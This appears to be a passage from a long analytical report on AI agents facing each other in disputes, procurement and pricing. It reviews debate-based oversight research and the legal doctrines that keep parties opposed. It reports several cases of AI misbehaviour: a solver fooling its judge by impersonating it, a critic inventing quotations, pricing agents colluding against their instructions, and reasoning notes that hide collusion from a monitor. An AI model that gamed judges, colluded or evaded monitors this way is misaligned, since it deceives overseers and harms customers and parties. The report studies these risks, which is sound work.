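If the decider also uses a model, that model may be swayed by whether a person or a model wrote the argument. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, had language models choose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, research paper or film. The models chose the AI-written version more often than human judges did, and the gap was largest for products. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reports that every model tested chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77 and 95 percent of the time, while people chose them 36 percent of the time. A public buyer that scored tenders with such a model might mark down a small firm for writing its tender without AI.

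If both parties use AI, this preference should largely cancel out, unless the decider's model favors its own text over other models' text. Żatuchin tested for this in the same data and found that models chose their own text about 2 percentage points more often than expected from their general preferences, a difference that could easily be chance. The data can't rule out an effect below about 4 points, and the models tested are now old.

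The effect seems stronger in AI screening of job applications, but the evidence doesn't show how much a candidate would gain by switching from another model to the screener's. In simulations in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), candidates who used the screener's own model were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than those who submitted human-written résumés. That difference combines a preference for AI writing in general with a preference for the screener's own. Two remedies more than halved the bias.

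A model's preference for its own content may be more serious than a preference for its own style. Żatuchin also analysed an experiment by Tan and colleagues in which models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from documents and one written by a model. The models favoured the AI-written passage about 15 percentage points more when they had written it themselves. The estimate is very imprecise because it rests on only four models, and passages from a related model had a similar effect. Żatuchin points out that a model's own passage repeats information already in the model. If that information is wrong, an auditor's model might accept a client's mistaken explanation because the same model wrote it.

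### Agreeing without communicating

Similar models can also make the same choice without exchanging messages. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with no right answer, such as choosing one of five days and times. In one version, the task was simply to pick an option, with no mention of another player. Human participants' choices matched only slightly more often than chance. Choices from three versions of Llama matched about twice as often as chance, and those from two versions of Qwen nearly as often. When the task was to match another player, groups from one model family did better than mixed groups.

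Tacit collusion between bidders starts with a similar matching task, and two agents from one model family might both choose the same round number. But in these games both players gain by matching and neither gains by undercutting, so the results are weak evidence about whether a high price would last. Using a different model is not a reliable safeguard either. Cahyono found that pairs often resumed accepting unverified work after a different model replaced one of the agents.

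### One vendor for many landlords

Competitors can act alike even without similar models if they all take advice from one vendor. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Renters, the Justice Department and several states accused the company or its clients of fixing prices. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private information about their leases and empty apartments, and that its software used this information to recommend rents to each of them, so no landlord had to speak to another.

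An example shows why such a vendor could raise rents. Two landlords each own a building with 90 tenants who pay $2,000 a month. If the first landlord cuts the rent to $1,900 and attracts eight tenants from the second, the first building's monthly income rises from $180,000 to $186,200, so a landlord acting alone would make the cut. But the second building's income falls to $164,000, and the two together lose $9,800 a month. A vendor that wanted to maximise its clients' combined income would advise against the cut. Even a vendor that advised each landlord separately could discourage the cut by using the second landlord's private data to predict how that landlord would respond.

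The defendants deny wrongdoing. RealPage has argued that landlords are free to reject its recommendations and that the software also recommends lower rents when demand is weak. No court has decided the question in the renters' main case. According to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official settlement website, the settling defendants agreed to create a fund of about $360 million and change their practices. The case covers people who rented from users of the software between October 2018 and November 2025. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reported in early November that a federal court had approved the settlement.

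Governments have mostly settled too. In November 2025, the Justice Department announced a proposed settlement with RealPage that would restrict its use of competitors' private data. Blackstone's subsidiary LivCor later agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case* reported that the District of Columbia, which brought its own case, obtained another $9.3 million from two landlords. These payments don't establish how much the software raised rents, since a defendant may settle a weak claim to avoid the cost of a trial.

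### One vendor for many insurers

MultiPlan, which renamed itself Claritev in 2025, recommends what insurers should pay doctors and hospitals outside their networks. Healthcare providers allege that competing insurers act as a cartel of buyers and pay too little. They say the insurers share information through MultiPlan and follow its recommendations, so a doctor who rejects one insurer's low payment can't expect a better one from another. MultiPlan and the insurers deny that they have an agreement. They say each insurer decides for itself what to pay and that the service protects employers and patients from excessive bills.

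In June 2025, a federal judge in Chicago let most of the providers' claims go ahead, without deciding whether they were true. *New lawsuit accuses MultiPlan, insurers of out-of-network pricing "cartel"* (Romero, 2026) describes another complaint, filed in July 2026 against MultiPlan and about two dozen insurers and plan administrators. It alleges that the effects reached insurers that never used MultiPlan. This is plausible if the other allegations are true, because a doctor with worse alternatives has to accept less from every insurer.

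Both disputes show that a shared supplier can become a legal problem even when its clients keep their own staff and make the final decisions. Neither dispute depends on language models. In MultiPlan's case, each doctor still faces an insurer as an opponent, but may have lost the benefit of competition among insurers.

### When the vendor serves both opponents

A vendor that serves both sides of a dispute has different incentives from one that serves competing businesses. Rival landlords can all gain from higher rents, so a vendor can sell them a way to stop competing. But when a hospital and an insurer dispute a $3,000 claim, whatever one gains, the other loses. The vendor may even profit from escalation, by selling the hospital a tool for writing appeals and then selling the insurer a tool for answering them.

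The two opponents can still have a common interest at someone else's expense. If appeals cost both sides more than they are worth, a vendor could offer to settle all small disputes by a formula, which might save everyone money. But if the insurer can recover the cost through premiums, neither client has much reason to object when the formula pays too much. The vendor might also learn how far each side will go before it gives up, and leaking that to the other side would do more damage than leaking ordinary business data.

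Stanford HAI found that some healthcare vendors already sell to both insurers and providers. Optum, whose software checked prescriptions at the Cleveland Clinic, belongs to the same group as UnitedHealthcare, a large insurer. In 2022, the Justice Department tried to stop that group from buying Change Healthcare, partly because Change handled data from rival insurers. A federal judge allowed the purchase on the condition that the group sell one product. He reasoned that the group had strong commercial incentives to keep the data separate, since misusing it would drive customers away.

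There seems to be no published account of AI agents from the same vendor opposing each other in a lawsuit or an audit. It has presumably happened in lawsuits, because many large law firms buy the leading legal AI products and litigate against one another. An auditor and its client could also use the same underlying model through differently named products, and they might not know it.

### Can one model still serve both sides?

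There is a good argument for giving both sides the same model. A tenant and a large landlord would have equally capable tools, which can restore the advantage of having the stronger case. They would also get similar estimates of a claim's value, which make it easier to settle.

Two sides that rely on the same model may settle for the wrong amount. Suppose a plaintiff has a 60 percent chance of winning $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $10,000. With correct estimates, the two sides would settle for between $50,000 and $70,000. If a shared model estimates the chance at 40 percent, they will settle for between $30,000 and $50,000, and both will think the amount is fair. If the model undervalues every claim of that type, few will reach trial, so few verdicts will reveal the mistake.

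Two agents built on the same model can still behave differently if they have different instructions and private files. An insurer's agent told to find fault may notice an error that the same model would miss if asked only for an opinion. Most of the measurements above come from models that answered the same questions without being told to attack each other's answers, so they may overstate how much two real opponents would miss. But reading an opponent's argument could also lead an agent to repeat the opponent's mistake.

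Changing how a model does a task reduces matching errors somewhat. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models translated programming tasks into pairs of formal specifications. When the two specifications in a pair used different formal languages instead of the same one, the rate of matching errors fell from 25 to 22 percent on one set of tasks and from 10 to 6 percent on another.

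Giving each side separate files helps only with mistakes that come from the files. Suppose both sides use a model that misunderstands a billing rule that decides 4 percent of claims. Both will get those claims wrong whatever documents they hold. Suppose also that each side errs independently on 6.25 percent of the remaining claims. Each side is then wrong on 10 percent of all claims, and both are wrong together on about 4.4 percent, almost entirely because of the misunderstood rule.

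Even different models may share a core of mistakes. Chen tested 67 models from 21 developers on mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 5.2 percent of them. The correlations between pairs of models implied that all would fail on only about 2.3 percent. The gap is uncertain because the result rests on 17 problems, but it suggests that every available model fails on some of the same problems.

Competition gives opponents some reason to avoid shared mistakes. An insurer saves money whenever its model finds an overcharge that the hospital's software missed, so it should be willing to pay for a model that fails on different cases than the hospital's does. The insurer has much less reason to look for mistakes that lower the bill, or for a wrong diagnosis that doesn't change the payment but stays in the patient's record.

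## Does a judge learn more from two opposed AI advocates?

An insurer's agent may find a hospital's mistake, but that helps only if the decider can tell that the insurer is right. AI safety researchers have tested whether deciders can do this. They expect people to struggle to check the work of AI systems that know more than they do, and hope that a second system could help by arguing against the first. Their experiments mostly use questions with known answers and put AI systems on both sides, so they give the best controlled evidence on whether opposing AI agents can help a decider reach the right answer.

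### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a debate between two AI systems before a judge who knows less than either of them. Each system sees the question and states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks one as the winner and the other loses. Developers would train the systems on many such debates, so that winning answers and arguments become more frequent. Unlike lawyers, the systems may choose which answer to defend, and both may defend the same one.

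Irving and colleagues illustrate the game by counting prime numbers, but it works as well with invoices. Suppose one system falsely claims that a company's million invoices add up to $50 million. The judge can't add up a million invoices, but the first system must also state a total for each half, and at least one of those totals must be wrong. The second system points to that half, the first splits it again, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single invoice, which the judge can read. With perfect play, a judge who can do only quick calculations could settle far harder questions this way than by checking answers alone.

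The zero-sum reward should keep debaters from accommodating each other, because one can gain only what the other loses. Two bidders for road repairs, by contrast, can both earn more if they stop competing. Repeating the debate doesn't change this, because taking turns to win would give each debater half the wins, which equally matched debaters would expect anyway. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both systems when both seemed honest, but warned that the two could then collude on lies that fit together.

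This argument is about incentives, and *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) notes that the 2018 paper didn't formally analyse the game. The reward gives each system an incentive only to win. Honesty is the winning strategy only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which depends on the judge. A judge who clings to a prior belief, can't follow the last step of the argument or prefers the longer argument may reward the wrong side. The two systems must also be about equally capable, or the stronger one could tell lies that the weaker one can't expose.

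### Two advocates, one adviser or none

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave two copies of GPT-4-Turbo a science-fiction story and a question with two possible answers. Each copy defended one answer over three rounds. The judges couldn't read the story, but the advocates could quote from it, and software marked which quotations were genuine. The study also tested judges with no help and with a single adviser, which defended the wrong answer half the time. Human judges chose the right answer 60 percent of the time without help, 78 percent with one adviser and 88 percent with two opposed advocates.

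A lone adviser is an easy baseline for debate to beat, because a judge who believed everything it said would be right only half the time. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a researcher says that a model judge in earlier work believed the lone adviser about 90 percent of the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), by the speaker's team, used a better-calibrated judge and trained a model to debate. Judges still became more accurate as the debaters became stronger, and no other arrangement the team tested showed a significant gain of this kind.

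A harder test for debate is whether it helps a judge more than having no adviser at all. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on nine tasks, with language models as judges. Two advocates beat a single adviser on every task. But debate clearly beat having no adviser only when the judge couldn't see the source text, and it did no better than letting the judge read the text. In mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge had the same information as the advocates but less skill, debate helped little or not at all.

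*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and 507 people across several experiments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technical developments. Carro and colleagues chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with help.

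| Judge | What the judge lacked | Single adviser | Two opposed advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Khan and colleagues) | The story | 60 → 78 | 60 → 88 |
| Language model (Khan and colleagues) | The story | 48 → 54 | 48 → 76 |
| People (Carro and colleagues) | Specialist knowledge | 51 → 49 | 41 → 58 |
| GPT-5.2 (Carro and colleagues) | Some skill | Not tested | 85 → 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Carro and colleagues) | Some skill | 84 → 77 | 85 → 79 |
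| Gemma 3 4B (Carro and colleagues) | Much skill | Not tested | 72 → 48 |

People in the newer experiment made a real but modest gain. Their accuracy rose from 41 percent to above 50, whereas changing their minds at random would only have moved it towards 50. But people who read debates ended only 9 points above those who heard one adviser, and with fewer than a hundred people in each group, that difference could be chance. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 46 to 65 percent. Discussing the case after reading the debate did not improve accuracy.

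*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that debate helps some model judges but not others. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a second said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged the solution. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic raised a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions by 14 to 16 points over letting the solver argue alone, though a simpler prompt halved the gain for one of the three. The other two pairings showed no clear change. Even with debate, the smallest model did no better than chance.

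The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. In the three of five pairings where this worked, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. A single critique helped as much as a longer exchange. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The critic was also free to agree with the solver, and the researchers accepted in an online discussion, *When does debate help a weak judge*, that this format isn't truly adversarial. The result is therefore better evidence that a competent second reader helps a judge than that opposition does.

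### What advocates learn when winning is the reward

Most of these advocates argued as instructed and were not trained on whether they won or lost. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) did train its advocates this way. One Gemini model learned two roles, a solver that answered mathematics problems and a critic that attacked the answers. A weaker model acted as judge and voted eight times on whether each answer was right. If six votes went to the solver, its reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. For comparison, the researchers also trained a solver with the judge but no critic.

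The unopposed solver learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or an opponent. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell, even as the judge gave it higher scores. With a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed close to that level. A solver trained on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent. The critic raised the peak only slightly, but the stability matters more, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

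The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every debate. This is the kind of escalation the contest model describes, because the critiques got longer without improving the judge's decisions. A limit of 50 to 150 words stopped it but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

The critic learned to nitpick whether it was told to be honest and confirm correct solutions or to make the strongest case against every solution, because either way it was rewarded more when the solver lost. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began to invent quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made the weaker judge more accurate but did not help the stronger one.

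In a concurrent experiment, reported in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) also trained models to debate mathematics, with less encouraging results. The solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that the starting model in that experiment could already solve most of the easier problems, whereas their own had much more room to improve. It isn't clear whether this explains the different results.

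Such tactics sway people too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In some debates, one side used extra length, needless jargon, logical fallacies or a misleading early emphasis. These tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points (uncertainty range about 3 to 14) towards the side using them, whether that side was right or wrong. A side that would otherwise have won half its cases would win about 59 percent. Both sides never used the tactics in the same debate, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effects would cancel out.

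### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the invoice example, the opponent can always tell which half is wrong. A dishonest advocate can prevent this by building an argument whose error nobody, including the advocate, can locate. Suppose an expert values a business in 100 technical steps. Both sides can see the result is absurd, so at least one step must be wrong, but neither knows which. If only one is wrong and the opponent must guess which to challenge, 99 times in 100 the judge will examine a sound step and accept the valuation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem and note that it arose on its own in earlier experiments (*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, 2025).

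*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces debates in which an honest side needs only a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent with vastly more. But the advocates must write out a complete argument that a person could check, which gives up the advantage of narrowing a dispute to a single item, such as one invoice.

In prover-estimator debate, the prover breaks its claim into parts, and its opponent, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true without having to find the flaw. The prover then chooses a part and says its probability is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that part until a person can judge what remains.

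In the valuation example, the estimator can give every step a 99 percent chance of being right. The prover doesn't know which step is wrong either, so it can't identify a bad estimate. Doubts of 1 percent about each of 100 steps add up to 100 percent, so the whole argument could fail every time. The judge therefore has no reason to accept the valuation. If neither side can locate a flaw, the side that made the argument loses, much as a court may reject a claim when the party with the burden of proof hasn't met it.

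A prover can also lose with a sound argument. Suppose all 100 steps are correct and the prover can show it, but the estimator gives each step a 99 percent chance of being correct. Each estimate is off by only one point, so the prover gains little by correcting it, yet the doubts add up over the 100 steps. The prover needs what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a stable argument, one that small doubts about its parts can't overturn, such as several separate valuations that agree. They prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can win. They also prove that an honest estimator can on average defeat a false argument, stable or not, using roughly as much computation as its opponent.

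An early version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, and a July 2026 version corrected the error. The guarantees assume that each side responds almost as well as possible to the other. Training may not produce models that do this, so the proof doesn't show that the method would work in practice.

### When the judge is a language model

A language model may also decide cases differently from a human judge. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges and 91 students had decided in earlier experiments by Spamann and Klöhn. The case had four versions, in which the defendant was either remorseful or defiant and an earlier ruling supported either upholding or reversing the conviction. GPT-4o decided each version 25 times.

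GPT-4o largely followed the earlier ruling and ignored the defendant's character, while the human judges were swayed by his character and gave the ruling little weight. When the defendant was remorseful but the ruling supported conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, as did about 91 percent of the students but only about 40 percent of the judges. Posner and Saran call the model more "formalist", meaning it relied more on legal rules than on sympathy or a sense of the right outcome. Tests of other models gave largely similar results.

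The experiment used one case, and each version had only about eight human judges. GPT-4o is an old model, and it read summaries of the earlier ruling and the trial judgment because the full texts were too long. Following the earlier ruling also doesn't make a decision right. Posner and Saran point out that the model most closely resembled the students, whom most people would consider unqualified to be judges.

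Advocates before a formalist judge would gain less from making a client sympathetic and more from finding a helpful precedent. If the judge were a commercially available model, they could also test their argument on it before filing and rewrite it until they won. In a similar experiment by Khan and colleagues, advocates produced up to 16 drafts of each argument, and GPT-4-Turbo, which was also the main model judge, picked the most persuasive. This selection made the judge more accurate when two advocates opposed each other, but less accurate when there was only one adviser. This is the clearest evidence that adapting arguments to a predictable judge can improve decisions when advocates face an opponent.

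Other experiments suggest that AI advocates adapt to what they know about a judge. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models that could choose a side tended to prefer the one that matched a description of the judge over the one they had favoured beforehand. Liu and colleagues tested manipulated versions of their debates on six AI judges and kept only those that moved at least one judge towards the manipulated side and none away from it. These versions also influenced people, so an advocate might be able to test arguments on a model before using them on a human judge. No study seems to have followed advocates who knew that a particular AI system would decide a real case.

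### From debates to disputes

In the experiments with two assigned answers, one advocate always defends the right one. The judge therefore hears the right answer even if both copies of the model would have chosen the wrong one themselves. In a real dispute, two agents that tend to make the same mistakes might both overlook the correct reading of a contract, and the judge would never hear it.

The advocates in Khan and colleagues' study also read the same story, and software confirmed their quotations. An insurer often has no such access to a hospital's records. Irving and colleagues acknowledge this limit with the example of a coin toss, where a debate about how the coin landed is useless if nobody shows it to the judge.

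Advocates in the laboratory also have more equal resources. They are usually copies of one model with the same number of turns and words, unlike a tenant's free chatbot and a landlord's specialist legal agent. Liu and colleagues measured an 8.6-point shift from rhetoric alone, with no difference in the underlying evidence.

Real parties can also settle, which saves both sides the cost of a trial, so their dispute isn't zero-sum even though the award is. Settling may well be the best outcome for both, but the judge then never compares their evidence. The debaters couldn't settle, because the judge ruled on every case and neither side could offer the other anything for stopping early.

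## Which legal rules keep the parties opposed, and do they reach AI agents?

In most debate experiments, the researchers decide who argues for which answer. A court can't assign positions, so it relies on rules to ensure that the people in front of it really disagree and are held responsible for what they file. Public buyers, insurers and audit regulators have rules with similar aims. Most of these rules are older than AI agents and were written with people in mind.

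### Lawsuits between friends

In *Lord v. Veazie* (1850), the U.S. Supreme Court treated a judgment as void and the lawsuit as contempt of court because it found that both parties wanted the same answer. In Maine, John Veazie had sold Nathaniel Lord 250 railroad shares for $6,000 and promised that the company's shareholders had the right to navigate the Penobscot River. A month later, Lord sued him over that promise. The two men agreed on the facts, the lower court ruled for Veazie at their joint request, and they took the question to the Supreme Court. Moor, whose own claim to the river was at stake, then told the Court that Lord and Veazie were related by marriage and had invented the dispute.

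The Court accepted that opponents may cooperate by admitting facts they know to be true and skipping formalities, as long as they have a real dispute and adverse interests. By that standard, two AI agents that agree within minutes on which facts of a case are undisputed are doing something courts encourage.

In *United States v. Johnson* (1943), a landlord who opposed wartime rent control arranged for a tenant to sue him. The tenant used a false name, didn't read the complaint and never met his lawyer, whom the landlord's lawyer had found. The trial judge declared the rent law unconstitutional. The federal government, which had joined the case to defend the law, asked the Supreme Court to throw the judgment out, though it did not allege that anyone had submitted false facts. The Court agreed because the case lacked the "honest and actual antagonistic assertion of rights" that judges depend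 on. It added that even in a private dispute, a judgment can't stand if one party controlled the lawsuit by paying both sides' fees. In *Cleveland v. Chamberlain* (1861), the Court had already condemned a party that bought out the opposing interest and employed lawyers on both sides.

These cases would apply to a company that secretly ran the agents for both plaintiff and defendant, but not to a hospital and an insurer whose agents have both learned to let doubtful claims pass, because the hospital and the insurer still have opposed interests. The doctrine also relies on an outsider to notice the collusion. Moor learned of the lawsuit only after it had reached the Supreme Court, and the evidence of collusion was a family connection and a suspicious contract. Two agents that had merely grown lenient would leave no such evidence.

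Courts can also appoint someone to argue a position that a party openly gives up. In *Seila Law* (2020), the government agreed with a law firm that the law protecting the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court appointed Paul Clement, a former solicitor general, to defend the protection. He lost, but the justices heard both sides. The Court knew to appoint him because the government had announced its change of position. A judge gets no such warning when an agent leaves out its client's best argument.

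### Representatives with interests of their own

In a class action, a few plaintiffs and their lawyers act for a group that may include millions of people, most of whom take no part. The defendant wants to pay little, and the class's lawyers may accept a settlement that is poor for the class but pays them well. Both sides may then want the judge to approve the same bad deal. Federal rules therefore allow a settlement only if the judge finds it fair, reasonable and adequate, and they let class members object, as in the RealPage settlement. The judge must also consider whether the two sides negotiated at arm's length. This standard is flexible enough to cover AI. A judge could ask which agents negotiated, who supplied them and what instructions they had, though the rule doesn't require it.

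Conflict rules for lawyers are less flexible. Under the American Bar Association (ABA) model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, a lawyer can't represent both sides of the same lawsuit, even if both agree. One lawyer's conflict usually extends to the whole firm, but not to a software supplier. Opposing lawyers have searched the same legal databases for decades without anyone treating this as a conflict, but those databases don't recommend a strategy, as an AI agent might.

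The ABA's first ethics opinion on generative AI, Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024, treats shared tools mainly as a threat to confidentiality. According to LawSites' *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI, ABA Says Lawyers Must Have* (2024), lawyers should sometimes get a client's informed consent before using AI, particularly a "self-learning" tool that might reveal the client's information to others. The opinion comes closest to addressing shared advisers when it repeats older outsourcing advice that lawyers should understand how a supplier checks for conflicts among its customers. A Texas opinion of February 2025 also focuses on competence, confidentiality, verification and fees. No bar opinion seems to have treated a vendor that serves both opponents as a shared adviser.

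Doing so would disrupt many cases. If three vendors had 50, 30 and 20 percent of the market and opposing firms chose independently, the firms would share a vendor in 38 percent of disputes. The rules for expert witnesses offer a narrower approach. Courts can disqualify an expert who changes sides after learning the first side's secrets. An AI agent that retained one side's strategy while working for the other would raise the same problem, but two copies of a model with separate files would not. Neither approach deals with correlated error, because two copies that leak no secrets can still misread a statute in the same way.

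The law protects auditors' independence partly by limiting how long they can serve a client. After the collapse of the energy company Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 limited the lead partner to five years on one client. It also barred auditors of listed American companies from keeping a client's books or designing its financial systems. The European Union requires listed companies to change the whole audit firm, generally after ten years, though countries may allow longer.

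Partner rotation brings in someone who has no friendships at the company and no earlier judgements to defend. A new partner who inherits the firm's AI tool, with the same settings and its notes from earlier years, brings a less fresh view. In Cahyono's experiment, erasing the agents' memories ended their habit of accepting unverified work more reliably than replacing a model did. An audit firm might therefore gain more from clearing an agent's notes than from changing the model. Independence rules cover financial, employment and business ties between auditor and client, and none seems to require either step.

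### Certifying an independent bid

Companies that bid for fixed-price US government contracts usually have to certify that they set their prices alone. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Certificate of Independent Price Determination* (1985), a bidder declares that it did so without "any consultation, communication, or agreement" with a competitor for the purpose of restricting competition. The declaration covers the prices, how the bidder calculated them and its decision to bid. The bidder also promises not to knowingly disclose its price to a competitor before the government opens the bids. SamSearch's *FAR 3.103-1—Solicitation provision* notes some exceptions, such as purchases under simplified procedures. A false certificate can support a separate criminal charge against human conspirators.

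The certificate is still in the procurement regulation, which the government began rewriting in 2025. A Commerce Department memorandum, Bradley (2025), *Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Class Deviation for FAR Parts 1 through 53*, kept the part on improper business practices with minimal deletions. The contents list of the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 52* still lists the certificate under its old number, 52.203-2. *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) describes the first four of twelve planned proposals for permanent rules. According to Lesprom's *U.S. FAR Council proposes streamlined federal acquisition regulation framework*, the government also asked for comments on renumbering its clauses, so the certificate's number could still change.

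Suppose two road contractors use separate AI agents, and each contractor's managers tell their agent only to maximise profit. Both agents learn from published awards that a low bid provokes more low bids, so they keep their prices high. The agents have not consulted, communicated or agreed with each other, and the managers had no purpose of restricting competition. Both contractors could probably sign the certificate truthfully.

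The signature requirement is also written as if a person set the price. FindLaw's *Certificate of Independent Price Determination* lets an authorised agent (meaning a human representative) sign for the people responsible if the agent has not "personally participated" in forbidden conduct. If software chose the bid, a manager may be able to vouch for his own conduct while knowing little about how the software reached the figure.

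A shared vendor is a harder case. Two contractors that independently bought the same pricing tool have not discussed their methods with each other. If the tool used one contractor's planned bid to advise the other, the bid would indirectly reach a competitor, but the first contractor would break its promise only if it knew the tool was doing this.

### Why matching high prices is usually lawful

American competition law has a similar gap. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and a petrol station that copies the price across the street has not made an agreement. In 1993, the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". One reason is that a ban would be hard to enforce, because a judge would have to order the station to ignore its rival's price, which no sensible business does, or tell it what to charge.

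The difficulty of proof also protects firms that did agree. The rule that a complaint must be plausible before discovery begins comes from a 2007 competition case, in which customers accused telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court held that parallel behaviour alone was not enough to make a complaint plausible. Customers who can see only matching prices therefore seldom reach discovery, where they could demand the emails, or the agent's messages, that might reveal an agreement.

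Another federal law, which doesn't require an agreement, lets the Federal Trade Commission act against "unfair methods of competition". The Commission has accused Amazon of using an algorithm that raised prices where it predicted other shops would follow. Amazon denies breaking the law. If the Commission wins, the case would give it a way to act against companies whose software invites rivals to follow a price increase. The case would be less useful against two agents that start with high prices and leave them there.

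Two state laws passed in 2025 make some cases easier for plaintiffs. California's, in force since January 2026, covers "common pricing algorithms", which two or more people use and which rely on competitors' data. It prohibits using one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing someone into following its recommendations. Under the law, a complaint must make an agreement plausible but need not rule out that the firms acted independently. New York's law covers rented homes. Landlords who knowingly or recklessly set rents with software that coordinates prices among them count as having made an illegal agreement.

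The New York law therefore removes the need to show an agreement when landlords share software, while California's mostly makes an agreement easier to allege. Both laws fit cases like RealPage's better than they fit the pricing experiments, in which each firm had its own agent. A plaintiff in California might argue that a model such as GPT-4 is itself a common pricing algorithm when rival firms all use it with competitors' prices, but would still have to show an agreement or coercion. Courts have not yet settled how broadly that definition applies.

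### Should a pricing agent have to pass a test?

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, the 2026 paper that found DeepSeek-R1 agents keeping prices high against instructions, proposes that regulators assume such agents collude. Before using one to set prices or output, a company would have to show that the agent competes in simulations resembling the company's market.

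The proposal builds on 2018 work by the economist Joseph Harrington, who identified two ways to police pricing software: examining how it works and testing how it behaves. The paper rejects the first method for AI agents that reason in writing. Its researchers steered DeepSeek-R1 agents towards extreme collusion or strong competition, and a second language model that read the agents' reasoning couldn't tell the two apart. Fish and colleagues learned something from their agents' notes, but an investigator can't rely on them if a company can alter an agent's behaviour without changing what its notes seem to mean.

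One objection is that people may lawfully watch their rivals and follow their prices, so machines should be allowed to do the same. The paper replies that the law tolerates this in people because they find it hard to sustain, whereas AI can sustain it more easily. That reply doesn't address the difficulty of telling a firm how to price, but certification avoids it, because a regulator can refuse to approve an agent without telling anyone what to charge.

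Other critics think courts could manage with economic evidence, such as the number of competitors and how much prices vary. The paper responds that prices can be high for many innocent reasons, so courts would either miss collusion or punish lawful conduct. It also argues that competition among AI vendors probably won't help, since the vendors' customers want software that raises profits. This second argument is probably right for pricing tools, where the people who pay the higher prices don't choose the software.

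The strongest practical objection to certification is that nobody has yet built a reliable test. The paper reports early success in steering agents towards competition but says comprehensive certification still needs work. An agent's behaviour also depends on its opponent, so the same agent could pass against some rivals and fail against others. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, prices ended much lower when a language-model agent faced a simpler learning program than when it faced a similar agent. An agent might also need retesting whenever its developer updated the model or the firm changed its instructions. Certification looks more workable for a regular tender with a few known bidders than for every shop that lets software set prices.

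### Who answers for a court filing?

A lawyer must sign every filing in an American federal civil case, or the party must if there is no lawyer. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the signer certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry, have no improper purpose such as harassment, and have support for the legal and factual claims. An opponent who wants a penalty must usually give the signer 21 days to withdraw the filing first. The rule covers AI-drafted filings fairly well because the signer is responsible whoever wrote them, but it doesn't limit the number of filings.

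Another federal law addresses volume more directly by letting courts make lawyers who multiply proceedings "unreasonably and vexatiously" pay the extra costs they cause. Courts disagree on whether the law covers people without lawyers, who account for much of the recent growth in filings. It is also hard to call a litigant vexatious if each motion has some chance of success, even when the combined cost is out of proportion to the dispute.

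Neither rule deals with a lawyer who files too little. A client can sue for negligence but generally has to prove that a more careful lawyer would have got a better result. To do that, the client first has to discover the argument that the lawyer's AI agent missed or decided not to make.

### Denials that a clinician must decide

Health insurers face more specific rules. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes laws that a growing number of states have passed on using AI to decide whether treatment is medically necessary. The table lists one requirement from each of five states and a weakness that each requirement would leave.

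| State | Requirement | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
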